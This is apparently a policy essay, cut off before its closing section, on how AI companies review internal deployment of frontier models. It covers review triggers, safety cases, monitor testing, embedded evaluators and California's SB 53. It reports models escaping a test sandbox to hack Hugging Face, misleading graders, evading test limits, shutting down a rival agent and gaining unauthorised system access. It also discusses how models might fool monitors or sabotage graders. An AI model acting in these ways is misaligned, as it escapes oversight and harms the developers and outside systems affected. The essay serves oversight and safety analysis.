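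That automatic rule is hard to trigger. Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents in August, which is clearly large-scale, but the company rated none of its AI R&D work as fully autonomous. On those ratings, the rule wouldn't have applied, and whether the deployment was covered would have depended on Anthropic's own judgement of the risk.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. The 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use. If staff start using a model on 1 September and Anthropic makes the determination on 20 September, the analysis is due on 20 October, after seven weeks of use. The Indian Express lists three internal models that finished training between July and October, so staff may already be using a newer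 model for much of their work by the time an analysis appears.

Anthropic also has to explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to deploy such models internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. People may decide more carefully if they know they will have to defend the decision in public. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so some internal deployments presumably need the officer's approval. But the policy doesn't require a published analysis or a safety case before Anthropic uses a model internally.

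Even the November determination may not require Anthropic to get an outside review yet. The company must get one when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the AI R&D threshold. But it based the determination on future models, so it could argue that none of its current models has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical level. At High, it requires only security controls at that stage. For large-scale internal deployment, a model rated High for cyber also needs safeguards against misalignment, but a model rated High for self-improvement does not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, welcomed the attention to internal deployment but pointed out that only the cyber category had this requirement.

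Two other passages in the framework could extend safety reviews to more internal models. OpenAI has to run capability tests on "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The framework also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model at High in any category can act autonomously over long periods. If OpenAI treated that response as mandatory, a model that was High for self-improvement and could work alone for days would need something close to a safety case.

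OpenAI has read these duties narrowly before. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber. In February, critics said OpenAI hadn't put in place the misalignment safeguards it required for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model hadn't shown.

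The critics' reading is better, because the words "in conjunction with" appear in OpenAI's description of the risk, but its list of required safeguards contains no such condition. The dispute also shows why drafters need to be clear about when a duty applies, since people were arguing about this as soon as a model reached the level.

OpenAI has since gone beyond the 2025 text. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new AI laws, covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that come from models getting around oversight. The more useful change came in August, when OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring is a safeguard, not an approval, but the requirement applies to runs of any size, and nobody has to decide first whether a run is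 a deployment.

### Four possible triggers

A rule could require a review based on the deployment's scale or on the agents' autonomy, access or capability. Suppose a company assigns 60 agents to maintain the software that grades its next model during training. The agents run on last year's model, which is below every capability threshold. They work for eight hours overnight and can change the grading code without asking anyone, but they have no internet access and can't copy any model's weights.

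The table applies one possible version of each trigger to this deployment, then changes one feature at a time.

| Trigger for a review | The 60 agents | A person approves every change | 5,000 agents that can only read the code | The 60 agents use the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: at least 1,000 agents at once | No | No | Yes | No |
| Autonomy: over two hours without human approval | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
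| Access: can change training, grading, monitoring or security systems | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability: model at or above an early-warning level | No | No | No | Yes |

Scale is easy to count and is a sensible trigger for reviews meant to prevent rare accidents. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something seriously harmful, 60 agents would do so about once in 46 years, and 30,000 agents about once a month. But this assumes the agents fail independently. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a situation that misleads one may mislead them all. A company could also stay under the limit by splitting a project in two. Counting computing power would prevent that, but 60 agents on an old model use very little of it.

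The autonomy trigger measures how much can go wrong before anyone looks. If each of the 60 agents makes a change every ten minutes, they will make 2,880 changes in an eight-hour night. The deployment would no longer meet the trigger if a person had to approve each change, but that person would have to approve six a minute all night. A good autonomy trigger therefore counts only the checks that a person has time to do properly.

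An agent's access is the best guide to how much damage its deployment could do. A weakened grader affects every exercise the next model trains on, even if only one agent weakened it. Companies already record who has permission to change what, so an auditor can check a trigger based on access fairly easily. But these records show only the permissions the company meant to give, and a capable agent may find others.

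A capability trigger helps identify models that could hide what they are doing, and the companies' rules usually start with one. Google would not have to review the 60 agents, because their model is below Google's CCLs and TCL. The model is also below OpenAI's High level, and Anthropic would have nothing new to report because the model is no riskier than those it has already analysed.

That result is partly right. A model without much stealth would struggle to sabotage the graders for long unnoticed. But it could still weaken a grader by mistake, and the next model would learn from the flawed grader. An afternoon's review of the permissions and logs seems worthwhile, though a full safety case would be excessive. If the company swaps in its newest model, the work and permissions stay the same, but deliberate sabotage becomes a much more serious possibility.

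### The case for review before use

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that theft, misuse by employees and misaligned behaviour can all do harm while a model is still internal. A test shortly before release may therefore come too late, so METR wanted companies to test models earlier, monitor their internal use, and be more open about what they had built.

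Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed the argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). They worried that a company could automate its own research and set off very rapid progress that outsiders couldn't see. A misaligned system might gain influence over its successors in the process, or a few people at the company might gain enormous power. They recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, restrict who may use a model and for what, and share some of this information with governments.

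Both arguments were mostly hypothetical, but Anthropic has since provided a real example of the secrecy. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's speedup were all unreleased. A review tied to release would have missed the models that mattered most, and the public learned about them only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

Mistakes in internal deployments can also be harder to undo than mistakes in public releases. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a released model can cut off customers' access within hours. If it discovers that an internal model weakened the graders, it has to work out which later models trained on the bad grades, and perhaps retrain them. This is a reason to check the graders' permissions before the internal model is deployed.

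### What the triggers would have caught in 2026

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. According to Nolan, they reportedly operated on their own for days.

An autonomy trigger would have required a safety review in this case if it covered evaluations. A capability trigger set at High would have too, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. A trigger set at Critical would not have, since OpenAI hadn't classified any model at that level. The environment was supposed to be isolated, so an access trigger based only on the agents' formal permissions would not have required a review. It would have if it also counted the ability to run code next to systems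 with internet access.

A scale trigger might not have applied, since many people would not call an evaluation a deployment. Google's April definition has the same gap because it covers releases to employees. OpenAI made a similar distinction before July, when it focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and didn't monitor all the other runs that used tools.

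A review could still have approved the evaluation by mistake, for example if everyone believed that the isolation would hold. But OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that the evaluation was running without them. There can be good reasons for that, because testers often need to see what a model can do without safeguards, but a reviewer would have asked what was replacing them.

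A simple test might also have given a warning. After the attack, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests. At that rate, five runs would have had a 98% chance of showing at least one attempt. OpenAI designed the test with hindsight, but a reviewer of a hacking evaluation could reasonably have asked for something like it.

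A capability trigger can catch work that a scale trigger would miss, as OpenAI's pause on some internal uses of Astra shows. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet OpenAI's stricter security controls. The pause affected work of every size. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold.

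But the trigger came late, because OpenAI was already using Astra for those jobs. Companies learn how capable a model is partly by working with it, so a capability trigger will often interrupt a deployment that has already begun. Triggers based on access and autonomy could have prompted reviews of the riskier jobs before OpenAI had finished assessing the model.

A company would also find it much easier to dispute a model's capability than whether an agent had been running for more than two hours. After the July attack, several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but pointed out that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack might not have demonstrated. OpenAI didn't say directly whether the models had reached Critical.

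### Objections and replies

The most common objection to these reviews is that they cause delay. Suppose a company finishes a new internal model every six weeks, or about nine a year. If each review takes two weeks, the company spends 18 weeks of the year waiting, and a competitor that skips the reviews gets ahead. But later reviews can build on earlier ones. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards with few additions. If the first review takes two weeks and the other eight take two days each, the total is about a month. Staff can also use the new model for low-risk work during a review.

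The safeguards required by a review may take more resources than the review. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. If a company monitored everything and couldn't buy more chips, monitoring would take up a sixth of its computing power. Even if progress slowed by the full sixth, which would be a substantial loss, a company improving its models at 1.9 times its pace of a year earlier would still improve them at about 1.6 times that pace.

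Another objection is that internal use has no clear beginning. Researchers try an unfinished model, a colleague asks it for help with a bug, someone connects it to a code editor, and a month later it is running experiments without ever having been launched. But at some point someone gives the model permission to run code or change a shared system, on a specific date and usually with a log entry. The rule can require a review before that permission takes effect, including for training runs and evaluations.

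OpenAI has shown that a company can check work at this level of detail. Right after the July attack, it paused its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", but some of that cost came from doing the work all at once after an attack.

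A harder objection to answer is that a company that wants to use its new model will be reviewing its own plan to do so. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which can't block a deployment by withholding its opinion. Google doesn't identify its "appropriate governance function". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, although the company shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can report concerns.

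Outside reviewers can reach different conclusions, as METR did over Anthropic's July models. But METR's wider assessment took eleven weeks, and a company may have a better model by then. An internal reviewer could instead decide within days, and an outsider could check a sample of the decisions afterwards. Alternatively, outside evaluators could work permanently inside the company, which Anthropic has promised as part of its proposals for slowing the pace of development, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. These evaluators could read a safety case before a deployment starts, but they would need the power to delay the deployment.

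Some safety researchers worry that reviews would slow their own work, because they need the strongest models to study how those models misbehave. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a delay could leave a company with a dangerous model and outdated defences.

Exempting safety work for this reason would be a mistake, and it would be better to review it before other work. Building security infrastructure is one of Google's two examples of high-risk use, and an agent that maintains the monitors is well placed to disable them. Safety researchers also sometimes remove a model's safeguards on purpose. In August, OpenAI similarly gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its more secure research environments.

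### A rule that combines the triggers

No single trigger covers all of these cases, but a company could combine the triggers into a two-stage rule. A deployment that met the scale, autonomy or access trigger would get a short review, lasting a day or two. It would need a full safety case if the model was also at or above an early-warning level for AI research, stealth or cyber capability. The rule would cover evaluations and training runs in which the model can use tools.

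Under this rule, the 60 agents on last year's model and the 5,000 agents that can only read code would each get a short review. Moving the 60 agents to the newest model would require a safety case. Ten researchers who used that model only to discuss their ideas would need neither. OpenAI's July evaluation would have needed a safety case, because the agents worked for days and one of the models was already at High for cyber.

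Large-scale deployment of a highly capable model would therefore always require a safety case, and so would some very small deployments. The company would have to repeat the review whenever it gave the agents new permissions, replaced the model or increased the number of agents tenfold. The rule should treat a new model as above the early-warning level until someone has assessed it, so that a company can't avoid a safety case by delaying the tests.

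## Writing and reviewing a safety case for internal deployment

In a safety case, a company argues that one particular use of a model is acceptably safe and shows its evidence to someone who can refuse to allow it. The case applies only to deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a good case for letting a model answer questions about code is little help in deciding whether it may rewrite the code.

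Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, where designs change slowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats their suitability for a technology that changes as fast as AI as an open question. The doubt is reasonable, but a company still has to decide about each deployment, and a written argument lets other people check its reasoning. Fast change is a good reason to keep each case narrow and give it an expiry date.

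### From a deployment to a list of claims

Suppose a company wants its newest model to run training experiments with little supervision. The safety case starts by describing the deployment and its limits. Forty agents will work for up to 16 hours before a person looks at the results. They can write code, train small models within a fixed compute budget, and propose changes to the training library that every team uses. They have no internet access and can't open the weights of the company's main models or change the monitors. The approval lasts three months.

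The case also has to specify the exact version of the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that staff may use a version of a released model with more capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public version. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic separately assessed a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests.

Next, the writer lists the ways the deployment could cause severe harm, including by accident. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives a useful checklist of "privileged tasks", such as generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. The forty agents could damage the shared library and make the next main model less safe. They could also escape their isolated environment or report false results that persuade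 researchers to drop a safeguard.

If the writer of a safety case leaves a harm off the list, nobody will collect evidence about it. Someone outside the project should therefore draw up a separate list, then compare lists with the writer.

For each harm, the safety case then needs a claim specific enough to be disproved. "The agents are safe" is too vague to test. "No harmful change by these agents will get into a main training run" is better, because a single such change would disprove it.

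### Three kinds of argument

An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. Testers give the model good tools, ask it to do a task about as hard as the harmful one, and show that it fails. If the tests are sound, the argument doesn't depend on whether the model would try to cause the harm.

A safeguards argument is that monitoring, isolation or human approval would stop the model if it attempted to cause harm. Testers have to try the safeguards against an opponent at least as capable as the model, and repeat the tests as models improve.

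A disposition argument is that the model wouldn't try. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour in tests and real use, its training, and sometimes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This argument is the hardest of the three to establish, because good behaviour in many situations doesn't rule out bad behaviour in a new one.

Inability arguments weaken as models improve, and can do so suddenly. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the plan about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. A company that last tested its model at 70% could easily overestimate its safety margin.

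This argument is also particularly hard for an AI company to make, because it wants its agents to do long, complicated research without help. The better they are at that, the harder it is to argue that they couldn't carry out long, complicated sabotage. The company then has to rely on safeguards and the agents' disposition.

The balance between those two can shift during a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important once staff use the model for practical work and give it broader access. This makes sense, but it requires strong evidence about the model's disposition by the time internal deployment begins.

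### One claim, its evidence and its weakest link

The company in the example makes a safeguards claim about damage to the shared library: "If an agent proposes a harmful change, we will find and remove it before the next main training run." An automated monitor reads every proposed change, and a person investigates whatever it flags.

As evidence, testers plant 60 harmful changes among ordinary ones, and the monitor catches all 60. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful changes would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95^60). To show with similar confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1%, the testers would need to plant about 300 harmful changes and have it catch them all.

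False alarms matter too. If 40 agents each propose five changes a night and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, staff have four false alarms to investigate in the morning, which is manageable. With Anthropic's 30,000 agents, they would have 3,000.

The weakest part of the case is the choice of planted changes. The testers can plant only what they think of, and the new model may be better than they are at writing a harmful change that looks harmless. The company could ask the model to write some of the test changes, but the model might not try its best. More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this, so the writer should state the weakness and limit how much the case depends on these tests, for example by having a person read every change to the most sensitive parts of the library.

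The writer also states in advance that the claim fails if the monitor misses a planted change, if someone finds a harmful change in the library after approval, or if the model turns out to recognise the planted changes. If any of these happens, the agents lose permission to propose changes until a reviewer has looked at the case again. Without such a list, managers will be tempted to explain each failure away.

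The company then submits the case to a reviewer who can approve it, attach conditions or refuse. The reviewer needs the raw test results as well as the writer's summary, and shouldn't report to anyone whose project is waiting for the agents. If the reviewer hasn't finished by the deadline, the company should delay the deployment.

Approval for internal deployment is provisional because use can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI deserves credit for limiting access at first and pausing it when problems appeared, but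 the failures also show how incomplete its original evidence was.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 and concludes that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Two Anthropic researchers reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally.

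METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant its conclusion to cover future models within a stated scope. This saves work when a new model barely differs from the last. But a company should be wary of extending an inability argument this way, since a small improvement in the model may invalidate it.

In February 2026 Anthropic applied the approach to Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk very low. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* based part of the argument on experience with earlier models, training incentives, and the difficulty of producing a research model with coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic also cited its alignment assessment, which found no dangerous, coherent goals. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't have undermined that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

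So the disposition argument depended on an inability argument, because the good test results were convincing only if Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to fake them. If a model that was reliable on complex tasks produced the same results, Anthropic would need another reason to trust them.

METR read an unredacted copy of the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places. METR was much less satisfied with the automated R&D section of that month's Risk Report.

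The sabotage report also changed during the review. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommended reading the first review because it covered the report as METR originally received it. Keeping both versions of the report is good practice, because if a company improves its argument after criticism and only the final version survives, readers can't tell how good the argument was when the company relied on it. METR's reviews appeared on 12 March, 29 days after the first version, so they could do more to improve the next case than to stop this deployment.

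### The misalignment case in the August Risk Report

By August Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 in controlled, extreme tests. The model misled graders about its work, tried to get round the limits of a test environment, and shut down one of the competing agents sharing its workspace.

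Anthropic supported the new rating with eight claims, six of which form the core of the argument. "Covert capabilities" here roughly means skill at doing harmful things unnoticed. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a model's behaviour generally and "context-dependent" if it appears only in certain situations.

| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Main kind of argument |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Inability |
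| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Disposition |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Disposition |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Disposition |
| Catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be averted | Safeguards |
| Catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be averted | Safeguards |

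The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against the worst kind of misalignment, in which a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. If this happened, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company could avert a catastrophe. Its safety case therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely.

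It offers four reasons to think so: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports at most the conclusion that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", but Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" given all four. Combining the reasons this way works if they can fail separately. But if models have learned to look well behaved in tests, the alignment assessment would be wrong about the current model, and experience with earlier models might be misleading for the same reason.

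The verbal probabilities also allow a wide range of risks. If "very unlikely" misalignment means 2% and "somewhat likely" containment means 60%, the chance of pervasive misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is 0.8%, or one in 125. With 5% and 55%, it is more than one in 50. Also requiring strong covert capabilities, at a 10% chance, would not simply divide either figure by ten, because the three conditions aren't independent. A model with those capabilities would be better at both passing the alignment assessment and avoiding the monitors. The first claim in the table therefore supports most of the others, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

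The safeguards argument is more careful. Anthropic separates threats it could reverse from those it couldn't, and describes both monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action beforehand. This matters because engineers may be able to remove a bad change after a monitor finds it in the previous day's logs, but they can't recover stolen weights.

METR called its outside review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change any conclusions during that process. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Because the reviewers worked only from the company's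 own account, their agreement is a much weaker check on the facts than on the reasoning.

Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

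The incidents are therefore a good reason to re-examine the claim that known misalignment would do little harm. They don't refute it, because the harm was far from catastrophic and testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

Anthropic still rated misalignment risk "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Thezvi tentatively agreed but complained that the company ultimately makes its risk decisions based on "vibes". Listing what would overturn each claim in the safety case would address much of that complaint.

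### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

In September, OpenAI extended safety cases to training by proposing guidelines for reinforcement learning that rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The central claim in such a case would be that a training run is safe enough because the model is unlikely to attempt harm, could do little damage if it tried, and would be caught quickly.

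The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the evidence OpenAI wants. The company says developers should check that training doesn't reward cheating, measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set rates of recognition at which development can't proceed. They should also attack their own isolated environments to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is doing.

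OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines excluded internal and external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out fully would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

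Earlier that month, one of OpenAI's agents had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A safety case that relied on containment alone would have failed at that point, so a safety case also needs working monitors.

Those monitors have to be fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep running for an hour, which is acceptable only if it can't do anything irreversible in that time.

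By November OpenAI had gone further, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. This is close to a review before use, although OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the decisions.

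OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The decision is encouraging, but it came at the last of the three stages. It would be harder for OpenAI to refuse to let its own researchers use a model that would speed up their work.

### How reviews fail

Anthropic has warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). An eval, or evaluation, is much less useful when the model detects that it is being tested.

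Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency towards sabotage. A test that never raises a false alarm would expose the tendency 80% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that the test would expose the tendency only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 8%. The reviewer therefore needs to know how often the model recognises tests before giving any weight to the results.

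Evidence from the model under review has a similar weakness. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude may well find real mistakes, which would be useful, but its approval is much weaker evidence because a misaligned model would have a strong incentive to approve. Anthropic recommends validating AI graders against human experts, and the same check makes sense for AI reviewers.

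A tight deadline can force human reviewers to depend on AI as well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six, for a total of 18 working days among the three. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

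Redactions can hide the evidence for a claim even when the reviewers have seen it. Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models, has better terms than most reviewers. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but an employee's warning might still never reach the public.

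Reviewers who depend on the deploying team may not give warnings. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned this autumn, saying that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. Thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that the problem is the companies' culture more than specific rules. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, colleagues may now hesitate before telling an outside reviewer something awkward.

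### Access and the power to refuse

Internal committees can see the most and act the fastest, but they work for the company. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Outside reviewers are freer to disagree, but often have to work from documents the company has chosen. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months or longer, in an attempt to combine an insider's access with independence.

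In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, much as banking supervisors work inside banks. By mid-October Anthropic had granted that access to METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the step but argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

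In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raised the more basic objections that METR is too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The objection about closeness is easier to answer than the one about authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic over how confident the August report was about automated R&D.

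OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices but says their access is "nothing like employee level". They can't read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits who they can talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's promise.

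The projects are still substantial. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or about 24 person-months if they work full-time, compared with about six person-months for METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. Apollo's team will examine the questions that a safety case for internal deployment needs to answer: whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

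| Reviewer | Access | Power over a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal evidence | Recommends; leadership can reject |
| METR, August misalignment review | Internal version of the Risk Report | Comments after the fact; Anthropic could veto publication |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Employee-level, for about six people | None that Anthropic can't revoke, according to Gyges |
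| Apollo, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Publishes two reports |
| METR, at OpenAI | Saved versions and records of one large training run | Assesses misaligned behaviour in that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents, for six weeks | Assesses the tests; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

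Giving evaluators more access doesn't give them more power to stop a deployment. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw the day before the agents start may have no way to stop them, and a report three months later won't undo what they did to the next model. A company could fix this without handing over every decision by letting an embedded evaluator put any internal deployment on hold for five working days. Only a board committee could lift the hold early, and it would have to give written reasons that the evaluator may publish.

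## Legal duties and proposed waiting periods

A company can take away an embedded evaluator's power to pause a deployment unless a law guarantees that power. California and the European Union require AI companies to assess and report some risks, but a company can use a new model internally without permission from either. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei called for a federal law that would let the government block internal training and deployment. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build better ones.

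### Internal use under California law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish the transparency report required at release for a model it uses only internally.

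SB 53 also addresses internal use in its requirements for the framework, which must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to a check before internal use. But the law doesn't define "extensively", which is about as vague as "large scale", a term Google dropped from its own rules in April.

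The bill also leaves the content of the review to the company. According to a California Assembly analysis, it prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. Companies must then do what they promised, whether that was to complete a full safety case before any internal use or only to "consider relevant evidence".

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. If staff start using a new model the day after the company sends a summary, the state may not learn of it for three months. In that time, a company improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in almost six months. The public won't see the summaries, because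 the law exempts them from public records requests.

SB 53 doesn't name automated AI research, and its definition of catastrophic risk is poorly suited to it. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. This definition could cover a misaligned model that sabotages its successor, but it would not cover a company that doubled its rate of progress with aligned models, because faster research isn't an incident.

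The rules on incidents may be more useful. A developer must report within 15 days if a model deceives it to subvert its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. A company would probably have to report an agent that weakened the software that grades the next model and hid the change from the monitors, but not one that weakened the software by mistake. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI or merely exploited a flaw in its software.

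Employees are often the only people who know how a company uses an unreleased model. SB 53 protects those who report a specific and substantial danger, provided the report goes to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside researchers, so it might not have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators.

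The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that violates SB 53, but the law doesn't give any state official the power to stop a company from using its own model.

### New York and the European Union

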